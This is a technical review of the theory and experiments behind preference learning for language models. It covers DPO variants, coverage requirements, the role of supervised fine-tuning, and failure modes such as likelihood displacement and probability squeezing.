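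Ordinary online DPO samples two responses and requests rewards for both, so it needs more feedback when the reference policy's coverage is poor. An earlier algorithm, XPO, avoids this with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses. However poor the coverage, it needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rewards to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, where $d$ is the number of features. But nobody knows how to run XPO efficiently.

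Foster and colleagues prove that some cost in computation is unavoidable. Unless an algorithm requests rewards for a sizeable share of all possible responses, in the worst case it needs

$$T_{\mathrm{comp}} \gtrsim \min\big\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward and $\gtrsim$ ignores constant factors. The proof hides one good response among many useless ones. An algorithm can sample from the reference policy until the good response appears, which takes about $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ attempts, or it can search through possible settings of the weights, which takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$.

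The optimal policy never multiplies a response's probability by more than $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. In the earlier example of good responses that start at one in a million, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is about 22,000 at a $\beta$ of 0.1 and about a million at 0.05. The good responses are equally hard to find in both cases, but $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is lower at 0.1 because even the optimal policy rarely produces them under the stronger penalty. An algorithm that misses them therefore loses little.

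Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few rewards and keeps computation polynomial in $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. It samples many pairs of responses from the base model but requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ enough from those of pairs already scored. An annotator would see each new kind of advice for the panicking speaker without judging hundreds of versions of "practise your slides". Changing the training loss alone can't achieve this if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, because then no algorithm that explores only by sampling from policies in its own class can be efficient in both feedback and computation.

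These results apply to linear softmax policies, which correspond to a network with every layer frozen except the last. SpannerSampling relies on that structure. The lower bound covers a case where nothing the algorithm has seen helps it find the good response, whereas a real model's near misses often do. The theorems use numerical rewards, but Foster and colleagues say their main algorithms extend easily to comparisons.

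The framework also assumes that an algorithm can learn about responses only by sampling from a model. A human-written demonstration makes searching by sampling unnecessary, which helps explain why a small amount of SFT can replace a very large amount of exploration.

### The cost of long responses

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) relate the amount of feedback needed directly to the probability that the base model answers correctly. They study a linear model that generates a response of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $v$. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, and some setting of the weights scores every correct next token above the alternatives by a margin of at least $\gamma$. Under outcome rewards, only the complete correct response earns credit.

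If the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least $\alpha$, a version of policy gradient can raise it to $1 - \varepsilon$ with about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. A base model that answers correctly one time in 1,000 therefore needs about ten times as many queries as one that does so one time in 100, as long as $1/\alpha$ is the larger term. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm restricted to outcome rewards and the base model can do much better.

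Trouble comes when the base model is no better than guessing, because $\alpha$ is then $v^{-L}$. With a vocabulary of just four tokens, the expected number of attempts before the first correct response is:

| Length of response | Random guessing | Base model that gives each correct token 80% | Random guessing with a check after every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 3 | 20 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 9 | 40 |
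| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 87 | 80 |
| 50 | about $10^{30}$ | 70,000 | 200 |

The base model in the third column is far better than guessing, but the amount of feedback it needs still grows exponentially with length. In the last column, the amount grows only in proportion to length because checking every token, like giving partial credit, means the learner never has to get everything right at once.

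The theorem about process rewards, which check each step, has the same form. In the worst case, the number of queries falls from about $(v^L + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ to $(Lv + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$. The starting policy also only has to give each correct next token a reasonable probability when the preceding tokens are correct, rather than give the whole correct response a reasonable probability.

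Over many prompts, the number of queries needed depends on the prompts where the base model is weakest. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of prompts correctly at least one time in 100 and is no better than guessing on the other 10 per cent. Outcome rewards can bring the error down to about 10 per cent with a reasonable number of queries, but in the worst case reducing it further takes exponentially many, because what the model learns on the easier prompts doesn't help on the harder ones. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier. They prove that it can arise with any pretraining algorithm, unless the algorithm has enough labelled examples to reach the lower error without reinforcement learning.

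The same barrier appeared in a synthetic task with 128-token responses and 32 clusters of prompts. On four of the clusters, the base model gave the correct response a probability below one in a trillion. Training for 4,000 steps with outcome rewards left those probabilities at essentially zero, while process rewards raised their average.

Their evidence from a real language model is weaker. They sampled 64 answers to each of 500 maths problems from Qwen3-8B and its base model, and found that both got every answer wrong on some problems. But 64 samples are too few to distinguish problems a model can't solve from ones it solves 1 per cent of the time.

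The assumption of a single correct response overstates the barrier for most language tasks. There are many good replies to the panicking speaker, and only their combined probability has to be high enough for one to appear. The assumption about process rewards understates the barrier, because it means the learner has an error-free judge of every partial response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn such a judge efficiently. In ordinary preference learning, annotators compare finished replies, so their feedback comes at the end, like an outcome reward, though it also distinguishes bad replies from worse ones.

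Foster and colleagues obtain a similar saving without process rewards by letting the algorithm return to a partial response and continue it in different ways. The relevant measure is then the largest increase in the probability of any one token. This can be a factor of two even when the probability of a complete response of $L$ tokens increases by a factor of $2^L$, which is over a million for twenty tokens. The result requires assuming that a linear function of the model's existing features can represent how promising each partial response is. It is uncertain whether real models have such features at the start of training.

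### Losing coverage during training

All these requirements depend on how often the model produces good responses, and training itself can make such responses rarer. Huang and colleagues prove this can happen even when the base model has excellent coverage. In their worst case there is one prompt, and $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ for the base model is at most 6, so about one response in six is optimal. Twenty-five samples would include an optimal response 99 per cent of the time. Yet REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, first drives the probability of the optimal response almost to zero and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it, while the average reward rises throughout.

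A smaller example shows how a policy can improve on average while its best response becomes rarer. Suppose a policy writes an excellent reply (reward 1) 15 per cent of the time, a decent reply (reward 0.9) 70 per cent of the time and a useless one (reward 0) the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.78. When each response has its own adjustable score, the policy gradient changes that score in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage over the average. The excellent reply's score rises by $0.15 \times 0.22 = 0.033$ units, while the decent reply's rises by $0.70 \times 0.12 = 0.084$. When the scores are converted to probabilities, the decent reply's larger gain makes the excellent reply slightly less likely than before.

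Huang and colleagues call the extreme form of this coverage collapse. In their construction, if training is to end within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward, $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ grows along the way to

$$\exp\big(\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})\big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. If the hidden constant were one, $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ would reach 22,000 for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and about 54 trillion for 0.001. The theorem uses exact gradients, so larger batches would not help.

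A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The policy can get within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward only if the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ is small, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after coverage has become exponentially worse.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to use a strong penalty and repeatedly reset the reference to the current policy. Since two rounds at a $\beta$ of 0.1 have the same optimum as one at 0.05, resetting doesn't change where ideal training would end. It changes the path, because each round aims only for a nearby policy, which gradient steps can reach without losing the best responses on the way. If every round reached its target exactly, the shortfall after $t$ rounds would satisfy

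$$J^* - J(\pi_t) \le \frac{\beta \log \mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}}{t}$$

where $J$ is now the average reward without the penalty and $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the base model's coverage. With $\beta$ at 1, getting within 0.01 of the maximum would take about 180 rounds if $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}$ were 6, and about 1,400 if it were a million. The number of samples grows much faster than the number of rounds, roughly in direct proportion to $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}$, so resets protect the coverage that a model already has but do not make up for a lack of it.

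In practice, each round only approximates its target. Huang and colleagues prove that if the approximations are close enough, on most prompts every policy produced during training writes optimal responses at least half as often as the base model did. They apply the result to simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, the policy gradient algorithms most common in language model training, and to the method Moonshot AI used for its Kimi models.

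They also warn that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to collapse, because it has the same optimum as the penalised objective in their theorem. This argument is weaker than the theorem, since two methods with the same optimum can take different paths to it. The favourable result for on-policy DPO doesn't resolve the question, because it counts preferences rather than gradient steps.

The theorem also does not show how often collapse occurs in practice. It constructs one bad case, in which every response has its own independent score. The guarantees for complete algorithms assume linear softmax policies and treat each response as a single unit. Real policies generate responses token by token and can change the probability of a long response enormously. Huang and colleagues expect collapse to affect large networks too, but common training recipes take only one to four gradient steps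 per batch, often with no penalty, and still produce capable models.

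## Training runs that skip supervised fine-tuning

If the theorems are a good guide, preference learning on a base model with poor coverage should be very inefficient, and a little imitation should remove most of the inefficiency. Many researchers have tested this by leaving SFT out, but they use "SFT-free" to mean different things. It can mean that a run has no separate SFT stage, that its loss has no imitation term, or that the model never trains on demonstrations, even in pretraining. Most of the successful runs meet only one or two of these definitions.

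### Why developers put SFT first

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) explains that SFT came first to reduce the exploration needed during reinforcement learning and to shorten that phase. The researchers wanted to make a helpful assistant harmless without human labels for harm. They gave the assistant harmful requests, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and it usually complied. They then asked it to criticise its answer against a written principle and rewrite it. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, then began reinforcement learning, with an AI model judging pairs of responses.

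Bai and colleagues write that the main purpose of the supervised stage was to change the model's responses easily, "to reduce the need for exploration", and to shorten the reinforcement learning that followed. They don't say that reinforcement learning would have failed without the supervised stage.

Their method also shows one way a competent starting policy can be produced. The assistant rarely refused when it was given only the request, but it could refuse and explain why after the researchers led it through a critique and a rewrite. Fine-tuning then made refusal a normal response to the request alone. The probability a model gives to good responses depends on the prompt as well as the weights, which helps explain some apparently conflicting results below.

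### Ablations on Mistral 7B

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained the base model Mistral 7B in four ways. They used UltraChat, about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, for SFT, and UltraFeedback, 64,000 prompts each with four responses from other models scored by GPT-4, for preference learning. They tested the results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers to two-turn questions out of ten, and on AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

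| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Tunstall and colleagues conclude that without SFT, models "are not able to learn at all from feedback". Their sample outputs support a narrower conclusion. When asked what position a runner holds after overtaking the person in second place, the DPO-only model correctly answered second, but instead of stopping there, it went on to print the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The comparison also has no score for the base model, so we can't tell from it whether DPO improved Mistral or made it worse.

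The DPO loss may explain why the model never learned to stop. The chosen and rejected responses normally finish with the same end-of-sequence token. DPO raises that token's probability after the chosen response and lowers it after the rejected one, so the two effects largely cancel, whereas SFT raises it after every example.

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, repeated the comparison with DPO and the related methods IPO, KTO and CPO. They trained base Mistral 7B and an SFT version on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They tested the models on MT-Bench, GSM8K (school maths problems) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects).

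| Method | MT-Bench with SFT | MT-Bench without | GSM8K with SFT | GSM8K without | MMLU with SFT | MMLU without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.75 | 4.92 | 30.6% | 36.0% | 59.9% | 63.1% |
| IPO | 6.18 | 3.11 | 31.3% | 19.9% | 59.9% | 62.4% |
| KTO | 6.65 | 6.10 | 34.7% | 42.2% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| CPO | 6.40 | 6.06 | 27.9% | 34.2% | 59.1% | 62.6% |

Skipping SFT lowered DPO's MT-Bench score by nearly two points and halved IPO's, while KTO and CPO lost little. Without SFT, every method scored higher on MMLU, and all but IPO scored higher on GSM8K.

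The prompts probably explain much of this split. Saeidi and colleagues put five solved examples before each GSM8K and MMLU question, which shows even a base model what an answer should look like. MT-Bench supplies only the conversation, so the model must already know how an assistant replies and when to stop. SFT on UltraChat taught the model this but apparently reduced its knowledge, since the SFT model on its own scored 60.9 per cent on MMLU, lower than all four models that skipped SFT. The tables have no row for base Mistral, so they don't show whether preference learning raised the MMLU score or only lowered it less than SFT did.

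### What each loss contains

KTO and CPO maintained their MT-Bench performance without supervised fine-tuning for different reasons, which are clear from the terms in their losses. The comparison should also include ORPO and SimPO, two other popular alternatives to DPO.

| Method | Reference policy | Imitation term | What the preference term compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | How far each response's probability has moved from the reference |
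| IPO | Yes | No | The same, but aiming for a fixed gap |
| KTO | Yes | No | One response at a time against a baseline |
| CPO | No | Yes | The probabilities of the two responses |
| ORPO | No | Yes | The odds of the two responses, averaged per token |
| SimPO | No | No | The log-probabilities of the two responses, averaged per token |

CPO, short for contrastive preference optimization, began as a method for machine translation. Its loss for one preference pair is

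$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_c \mid x)$$

The first term is the DPO loss without the reference policy. The second is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response, weighted by $\lambda$. In Saeidi and colleagues' run "without SFT", CPO therefore trained the model to imitate some 63,000 highly rated responses while it learned to rank them. Its good score is evidence that SFT doesn't need a separate stage, but little evidence about whether a model can do without imitation.

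Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, make the merger explicit. They say that SFT "remains imperative for achieving successful convergence", and they build the preference loss around it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_c \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y_c \mid x)}{1 - p(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(y_r \mid x)}{1 - p(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gives to the response's tokens. The first term is imitation and the second compares the odds of the two responses. ORPO is mostly SFT with a mild penalty for the rejected response. For example, if the average is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral, the imitation term pushes the chosen response up about twelve times as hard as the preference term does.

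A small experiment shows why Hong and colleagues added the penalty. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on the chosen responses alone and also tracked the probability of the rejected ones, which the model never trained on. Both kinds of response became more likely. Imitating the chosen responses had taught the model to write dialogue, which both kinds have in common, but not which kind to prefer.

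ORPO works well from base models. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, won 71.8 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons after ORPO, against 50.6 per cent after SFT and DPO. The best Mistral model trained with ORPO was about level with Zephyr, although it had trained only on UltraFeedback. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says ORPO can omit the reference policy because its imitation term keeps the model close to reasonable text, as a KL penalty would. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that ORPO and CPO both drop the reference policy and add an SFT loss.

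Even so, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, got better results when they ran ORPO from SFT models than from base models. ORPO's chosen responses come only from the preference dataset, whereas a separate SFT stage can add many more examples.

Meng and colleagues' own method, SimPO, has neither a reference policy nor an imitation term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

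Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response should score above the rejected one. Without the division by length, the trained model wrote long, repetitive text.

SimPO's loss has no term that ties the model to its starting point, yet Meng and colleagues found that the model stayed fairly close to it. They credit a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models, and they warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its writing degenerates. But they never used SimPO to turn a base model directly into an assistant. They ran SFT on UltraChat before applying SimPO to base models, and their other experiments started from released chat models. Their results show that preference learning can work without a reference policy, provided the starting policy is already good.

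KTO is the most interesting case because it lacks an imitation term and still did well from a base model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced preference pairs with single responses labelled good or bad. With their default weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if the response is good} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big) & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases} \qquad \rho = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

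The baseline $z_0$ estimates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of a good response, or lowers that of a bad one, relative to this baseline.

KTO's separate treatment of good and bad responses matters once training has gone wrong. Suppose the log-probability of a good response has fallen by 20 and that of a bad one by 40, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and the baseline near zero. DPO's update depends only on the gap between them, so it raises the good response and lowers the bad one equally hard. KTO raises the good response about six times as hard as it lowers the bad one, because the bad one is already so unlikely. This should make KTO less likely to leave both responses improbable.

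Ethayarajh and colleagues found that Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. No other method they tested could do this. DPO without SFT produced models that rambled and invented whole conversations, much as in Tunstall and colleagues' samples, while KTO kept responses at roughly their usual length. For Llama 3 8B the differences were small and went both ways:

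| Training of Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then KTO | 10.6% | 60.2% |
| KTO only | 11.3% | 57.9% |

KTO's advantage over DPO may partly reflect the choice of learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO works best at two to ten times DPO's learning rate, but Saeidi and colleagues used the same rate for every method. A fairer comparison could raise or lower their MT-Bench scores.

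KTO's success is good evidence that a model can become an assistant without an imitation loss, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without demonstrations, because people or other models had written the good responses in the training data. KTO raises the probability of those responses even if the base model would never have written them, so good data can substitute for a competent starting policy. DPO can also learn from responses its starting policy wouldn't have written, but RLHF can't, because it reinforces only the policy's own samples.

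### How much SFT is enough

Developers who do use SFT may need very little of it. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) asked how to divide a fixed number of annotated examples between SFT and preference learning. They did over 1,000 training runs on models of up to eight billion parameters, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school maths.

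With fewer than 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. With more, preference pairs improved performance more for the same budget. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as training on 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. But skipping SFT hurt performance, especially in maths. Using less than 10 per cent of the budget for SFT before preference training raised performance on tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20 per cent.

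To find out why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to GSM8K problems at each stage. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, despite being told to reason step by step in a set format. Training on 10,000 preference pairs produced some reasoning but did not teach the model the format, and accuracy hardly improved. When they swapped 1,000 of those pairs for SFT examples, the model reasoned in the right format and got many more answers right. Instruction following, where the base model's style was closer to what they wanted, improved more gradually.

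One proposed explanation is that DPO penalises step-by-step answers because they differ so much from what the reference policy writes. Lowering $\beta$ weakens this penalty but helped only slightly, so the preference pairs themselves may also be poor at teaching a format that the model seldom uses.

This seems to contradict Saeidi and colleagues, who found that DPO did better on GSM8K without SFT. But they showed the model five worked solutions before each question, while Raghavendra and colleagues described the format in the instructions. The SFT data also differed, with general conversation in the first study and maths solutions in the second. SFT is most useful when it teaches a behaviour that the task needs and the prompt does not already bring out.

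Preference learning alone did little for the smallest models on any task, while larger ones learned to summarise and follow instructions when given enough preference pairs. But in maths, a little SFT helped even the eight-billion-parameter model, and it improved results with KTO as well as DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues' finding that KTO can work without SFT may therefore not extend to tasks where the base model starts out giving the wrong kind of answer.

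SFT examples are also cheap if another model writes them. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0023 for each maths solution from GPT-4o, so the 1,000 that made the difference would have cost around $2.30. Human annotators would charge several hundred dollars for the same number.

### A requirement with two parts

An experiment in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) appears to show a more basic limit on preference learning. It aimed to train a model to describe people in various occupations without gender stereotypes. Each sentence had to contain at least one word from a list of assertive traits, such as "ambitious" or "decisive", and one from a list of caring traits, such as "empathetic" or "loyal". The prompt did not mention this rule, so the model had to learn it in training.

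Mahesh trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with SFT on 750 sentences that met two conditions at once, and another with DPO on 750 pairs, each containing a balanced sentence and an unbalanced one. After training, 99.87 per cent of the SFT copy's sentences met both conditions, compared with 4.51 per cent of the DPO copy's. Mahesh concludes that preferences can't teach a model that two conditions must hold together, because they express a ranking.

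The conclusion is too strong. A reward of one point for sentences with both kinds of word and zero for all others expresses the requirement exactly, and a policy that maximised it would always comply. DPO's problem was more likely its starting policy. Mahesh also tested GPT-4o and two larger Llama models with no extra training, and they essentially never combined the two kinds of word. If Llama 3.1 8B was similar, it gave compliant sentences almost no probability before DPO, and the DPO loss doesn't require them to become common.

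The failures fit this reading. The DPO model had probably kept most of its earlier behaviour. Two thirds of its sentences contained neither kind of word, which Mahesh takes as a sign that it had learned a cautious strategy. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which had no such training, left out both kinds even more often, 87 and 82 per cent of the time respectively.

The comparison was also uneven. SFT used four times DPO's learning rate, and its examples came from 18 sentence templates that made the pattern easy to copy. Mahesh didn't try SFT followed by DPO, which is what most developers would do. The experiment started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through Meta's full post-training, so it doesn't test a base model. Although Llama was a competent assistant, it was a poor starting policy for this task. General SFT may not cover every behaviour that a developer later wants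 to reward.

### Reinforcement learning from base models

The best-known run without SFT used automatic checks instead of preferences. In their January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's researchers describe making an earlier model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. They rewarded correct final answers and responses that followed a simple format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

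R1-Zero shows that reinforcement learning on a language model can work without an SFT stage, but its starting policy was already competent. The base model solved these problems in about one of every six attempts, so a batch of samples would contain plenty of successes to reinforce. DeepSeek's prompt template also told the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, which partly served the same purpose as SFT in Raghavendra and colleagues' work.

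DeepSeek nevertheless restored SFT for R1. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages, and checking only the final answer does not correct these faults. DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long, readable solutions before reinforcement learning, partly to avoid an unstable early phase. It later fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples, and used preference-based reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness only after that. R1-Zero therefore does not show that a reward model trained on preferences would have worked on the raw base model.

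It is also unclear how much that base model had already learned from demonstrations. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though it said it had not added them deliberately. A base model trained on many chatbot answers has been trained on demonstrations, even if no developer labelled them as such.

OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, makes this easier to examine because the institute published the training data. The institute trained the RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the seven-billion-parameter base model, with separate runs for maths, code and instruction following. The model did not improve when trained with random rewards as a control, so the gains are unlikely to have come from bringing out memorised test answers, which almost any training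 might have done.

But the "Zero" refers only to the missing SFT stage. Late in pretraining, the institute had included instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later training. The base model had therefore already been trained to predict the kind of text that SFT would have used.

If "SFT-free" strictly means no demonstrations anywhere in training, neither R1-Zero nor the OLMo 3 runs qualify. Removing chatbot answers from the pretraining data would not be enough, because forums, textbooks and advice columns also contain many answers to questions. Researchers can get somewhat closer to this standard by starting reinforcement learning from an early pretraining checkpoint, when the model has been trained on much less of this material.

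## When the preference data come from another model

Reusing preference pairs generated by other models, such as those in UltraFeedback, is cheaper than collecting new ones, and good responses in the data can partly make up for a weak starting policy. But the annotators judged responses that the model being trained seldom generates, rather than its own.

In RLHF, the policy writes new responses, but a reward model trained on the original preference pairs scores them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tracked the accuracy of a preference model, which compares two responses directly, whereas a reward model scores each one separately. The preference model's accuracy fell during training as the policy's responses grew less like those in the original pairs. The policy's win rate rose and then declined as the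 policy moved away from the SFT model, and the preference model's growing errors are a likely reason for the decline.

DPO doesn't evaluate new responses from the policy during training. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the loss fixes only the relative probabilities of the responses in the data. Suppose the ideal odds between the warm and blunt replies to the panicking speaker are 9 to 1. A policy minimises the loss if it writes them 90 and 10 per cent of the time, but also if it writes them 0.9 and 0.1 per cent of the time and otherwise produces invented forum threads.

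### A gap without a level

The loss for a single pair is insensitive in the same way. Suppose the chosen response starts with a log-probability of -50 and the rejected one with -52, and the starting policy is also the reference. After some training, the chosen response has fallen to -55 and the rejected one to -70. Relative to the reference, the chosen response has lost 5 and the rejected one 18, so the gap between them has widened by 13. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO loss falls from $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.69$ to $-\log \sigma(1.3) = 0.24$, even though the chosen response is now about 150 times less likely than before.

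The loss would be the same if the rejected response had stayed at -52 and the chosen one had risen to -37, becoming 440,000 times more likely. Training on the pair also continues after the rejected response has become very rare. In the example, that response is already 66 million times less likely than it was, yet the update still has 43 per cent of its original strength, because the strength depends only on the gap.

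A log-probability of -50 corresponds to about two chances in $10^{22}$, so no user was likely to see that exact wording. A fall to -55 does harm if bad replies have become more likely in its place, but not if other good replies have.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

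DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer, and the lost probability can go to answers with the same meaning or the opposite meaning. Experiments with one-word answers produced both results. Each prompt gave a statement and asked the model whether it agreed. The models went through a round of SFT on the preferred answers, then DPO on a single prompt. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell at one point from 99 per cent to 3 per cent, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85 per cent to 1 per cent, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Base models without the SFT round behaved similarly.

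To see how training on "No" over "Never" can lead to "Yes", consider the network's last layer. The network represents the prompt as a list of numbers, $h$, and each token $z$ has a list of its own, $W_z$. The token's score, before the softmax, is the inner product $\langle W_z, h \rangle$. The DPO update moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$, so every token's score changes by an amount proportional to

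$$\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

Suppose each token is represented by two numbers, with "No" as $(-2, 1)$, "Never" as $(-3, -1)$ and "Yes" as $(2, 1)$. The first number represents agreement and is negative for both refusals. Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels most of the disagreement they share and leaves $(1, 2)$. This difference points slightly towards agreement because "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No".

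| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 85% | 0 | 24% |
| Never (rejected) | 10% | -5 | 0.02% |
| Yes (not in the pair) | 5% | +4 | 76% |

The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from about 8 to 1 to more than 1,000 to 1, as intended, but the model now usually outputs "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the network's internal representations over all the tokens of each response. Writing $H_c$ and $H_r$ for the two sums, they score a pair by

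$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses in a pair similarly. The researchers trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of characters or words the two responses shared did not predict the outcome.

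Razin and colleagues tried to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests more often. They sampled two answers to each request from the model itself and marked refusals as better than compliance. But the model already refused most of the time, so in over 70 per cent of pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the preferred one. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Training on pairs written by various other models and labelled by people caused no such drop, and the chosen responses became more likely.

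This complicates the idea that a model should learn from its own samples. Responses from one model tend to be similar, and a model can learn little about refusing from a comparison between two near-identical refusals. However, the researchers drew all the pairs before training began, so the experiment is not evidence against continually drawing fresh samples. If they had sampled again after the first few updates, the new compliant answers would have appeared in the data as rejected responses.

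### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found another way for the chosen response to lose probability, which depends on how likely the rejected response was initially. Because of the softmax, an update that lowers one token's log-probability reduces that token's score and raises the scores of all other tokens, each in proportion to its current probability. The score of a token at 70 per cent rises ten times as much as that of a token at 7 per cent.

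Take a model that is choosing among four tokens, and apply one large update against the rarest of them:

| Token | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | +0.70 | 80.3% |
| B | 20% | +0.20 | 13.9% |
| C | 9% | +0.09 | 5.6% |
| D (rejected) | 1% | -0.99 | 0.2% |

The rejected token, D, had almost no probability to lose, so nearly all of the ten percentage points that token A gained came from B and C, which nobody had rejected. If D had started at 20 per cent and B at 1 per cent, D would have lost much more probability and C would have fallen a little less, to 6.1 per cent. Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that the rejected option always falls and the most likely remaining option always rises. They also show that the other options lose more when the rejected one is already unlikely, as it usually is when another model wrote it.

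To look for the effect in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the chosen response, the rejected response and rephrasings of both became less likely. They also tracked the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. The combined log-probability of these tokens rose from -113 to -63 in eight passes through the data, faster than SFT had raised that of the chosen responses. They suggest that this concentration of probability helps explain why models trained for too long with DPO start to repeat phrases.

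The "No" and "Never" result, though, must come from the overlap between the tokens' representations, because squeezing can't account for it. When two one-word answers follow the same prompt, raising the chosen token and lowering the rejected one change every other token's score by exactly opposite amounts, so the two effects cancel. In longer responses the cancellation fails after the first word that differs, because the network is then predicting from two different texts.

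The squeezing effect makes the starting policy important even for a method that never samples from it, because probability moves towards whatever the model was already most likely to write. If that is a sensible answer, squeezing may do little damage or even help. If it is a continuation of the user's message, DPO can make that more likely, which would fit the rambling, invented conversations that several groups got from DPO on base models.

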